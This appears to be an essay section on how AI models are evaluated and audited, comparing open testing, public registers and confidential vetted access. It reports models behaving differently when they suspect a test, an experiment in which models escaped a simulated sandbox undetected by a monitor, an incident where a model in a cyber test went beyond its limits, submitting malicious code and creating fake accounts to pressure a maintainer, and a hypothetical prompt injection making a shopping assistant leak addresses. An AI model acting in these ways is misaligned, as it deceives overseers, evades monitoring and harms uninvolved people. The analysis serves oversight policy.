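### Models that notice a test

COVIDSafe had no way of telling that Jim Mussared was studying it. A modern AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

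AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being observed.

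In one experiment, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, which the 45 per cent figure excludes, so about 16 per cent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

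Anthropic has examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity to try to measure how often the model notices tests. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36 per cent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results are too favourable, and readers need to know by how much.

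The same doubt affects the comparison of Mythos 5 with its successors. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have detected the test.

This difference from apps is a reason to give researchers deep access, because they cannot examine a model's internal activity through an ordinary account. But ordinary users provide evidence that is hard for laboratories to create. They give the model real work, which it is less likely to mistake for a test, so their complaints may reveal behaviour that a formal evaluation would miss.

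### Tests that reach real people

Auditors of contact tracing apps could usually keep their experiments from affecting strangers. Iovino's team even put its fake phone mast in a metal enclosure. Tests of AI agents are harder to contain because the agent chooses many of its own actions.

In July 2026 AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model took action against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was then normal for such tests. Anthropic's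 safeguards for its generally available models were off.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its work. It had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

The risk in this case came from running a capable model with its safeguards off and a connection to the internet, which a member of the public with an ordinary account cannot do. AISI is a government body with specialist staff and had permission, and the four other Claude incidents also happened in authorised tests, so these incidents are not an argument against uninvited testers. Anyone who receives a model with its safeguards off and internet access, however well qualified, should have to show that they can contain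 it.

### The best case for open access

A researcher who needs nobody's permission can choose what to study and publish unwelcome findings without risking a contract. Raji and colleagues add that a company's own auditors tend to serve its customers and regulators, and to concentrate on problems that are easy to measure. A company that makes software for the police, for example, will listen to the police. Residents of the area where officers use the software are not customers and may want different things from it, and an outside researcher can take up their concerns.

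Supporters of structured access reply that such a researcher sees too little. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information will not by itself justify public trust, because many safety details are confidential for good reasons and need an expert to interpret them. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues partly support this, because their simulated auditor could not detect manipulated answers from the answers alone.

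Raji and colleagues want the law to support outside auditors. They criticise the EU's Digital Services Act for giving special access only to academics, but they do not ask for completely open access.

### The best case for structured access

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues for structured access. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to selected evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them.

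The cryptography discovery best supports this approach, because putting it in a public register would have been irresponsible. Tests that require a model without safeguards also support it.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

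The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges goes too far in writing that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In November METR told the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and METR would be unlikely to disclose that if it were helping the company hide something.

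Other industries offer more than these two options. Raji and colleagues compare audit systems by five features: who chooses the target and scope, how independent the auditors are, what access and legal protection they have, what standards they must meet, and what happens after the audit. Every system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, but the auditors' independence varied more. For example, public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private organisations check children's toys. Whether the auditor is public or private usually determines whether the company under inspection pays.

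By these measures, the volunteers who examined COVIDSafe were independent but lacked access, while METR has access at Anthropic but its independence is not secure. A legal right of entry could provide both access and secure independence. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

Official inspectors would still need outsiders. Raji and colleagues observe that public agencies have limited staff and tend to inspect in response to complaints or signs of high risk. A finding published by an uninvited researcher can prompt such an inspection.

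### One flaw report by three routes

Suppose a researcher called Maya is testing an AI shopping assistant that reads web pages and buys things for its user. She finds that when a shop's page contains a certain sentence, the assistant reveals the user's home address before the user has bought anything in 60 of 200 trials. Her report gives the sentence, the date, the product version and the results.

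**Open testing.** Maya publishes the report at once. Anyone with an account can repeat the test within minutes, and a dishonest shop can start using the sentence just as quickly. The company blocks the sentence the next day. Maya runs 200 more trials and sees no leaks, but because a model's responses vary, this does not prove that the leak has stopped. If it still happens with probability p, the chance of seeing none in 200 trials is

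(1 − p)<sup>200</sup>

This probability falls below 5 per cent only when p is above about 1.5 per cent, so the assistant could still be revealing an address on one such visit in 70. Maya then rewords the sentence and gets 20 leaks in 200 trials. The company has blocked her original wording without fixing the behaviour. She can prove this to anyone, but she can't tell whether the company changed the model at all.

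**A public register.** Maya sends the same report to a register like Switzerland's, run by a body outside the company. The operator forwards it to the company and publishes it after a fix or after 60 days, whichever comes first. Until then, only Maya, the operator and the company can reproduce the flaw, unless someone else discovers it. The company says it has fixed the problem, and the operator publishes the report with that reply. When Maya gets around the fix with new wording, she submits a second report, and the dated entries show readers that the first fix failed. This depends on the operator publishing every valid report, which the Swiss centre did not always do.

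**Confidential vetted access.** Maya works for a company-approved evaluator. She repeats the test with the filters off and finds from the model's reasoning that it often treats text on a web page as an instruction from the user. She finds the same fault in an unreleased model. Maya can warn the company that blocking one sentence will not help, and she can test the retrained model before customers receive it. But the company may remove the details others need to reproduce her result from her published report. If her contract ends before the retraining is finished, no outsider with the same access will check the fix.

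| Route | Who can reproduce the flaw | Who can publish it | Who can check the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open testing | Anyone with an account, until the company changes the product | Maya, immediately | Anyone, but only from the product's behaviour |
| Public register | Maya, the operator and the company at first, then anyone with an account | The operator, after a fix or 60 days | Anyone, with a dated record of earlier attempts |
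| Confidential vetted access | The evaluator and the company | The evaluator, after the company's redactions | The evaluator, including inside the model, while the contract lasts |

For a leak of home addresses, the register's short delay does little harm and gives the company time to act. If Maya's sentence instead made the assistant write a working attack on the encryption banks use, 60 days would be far too short, and she would need the confidential route. If the model's weights were already public, none of the routes could remove the flaw from the copies people had downloaded.
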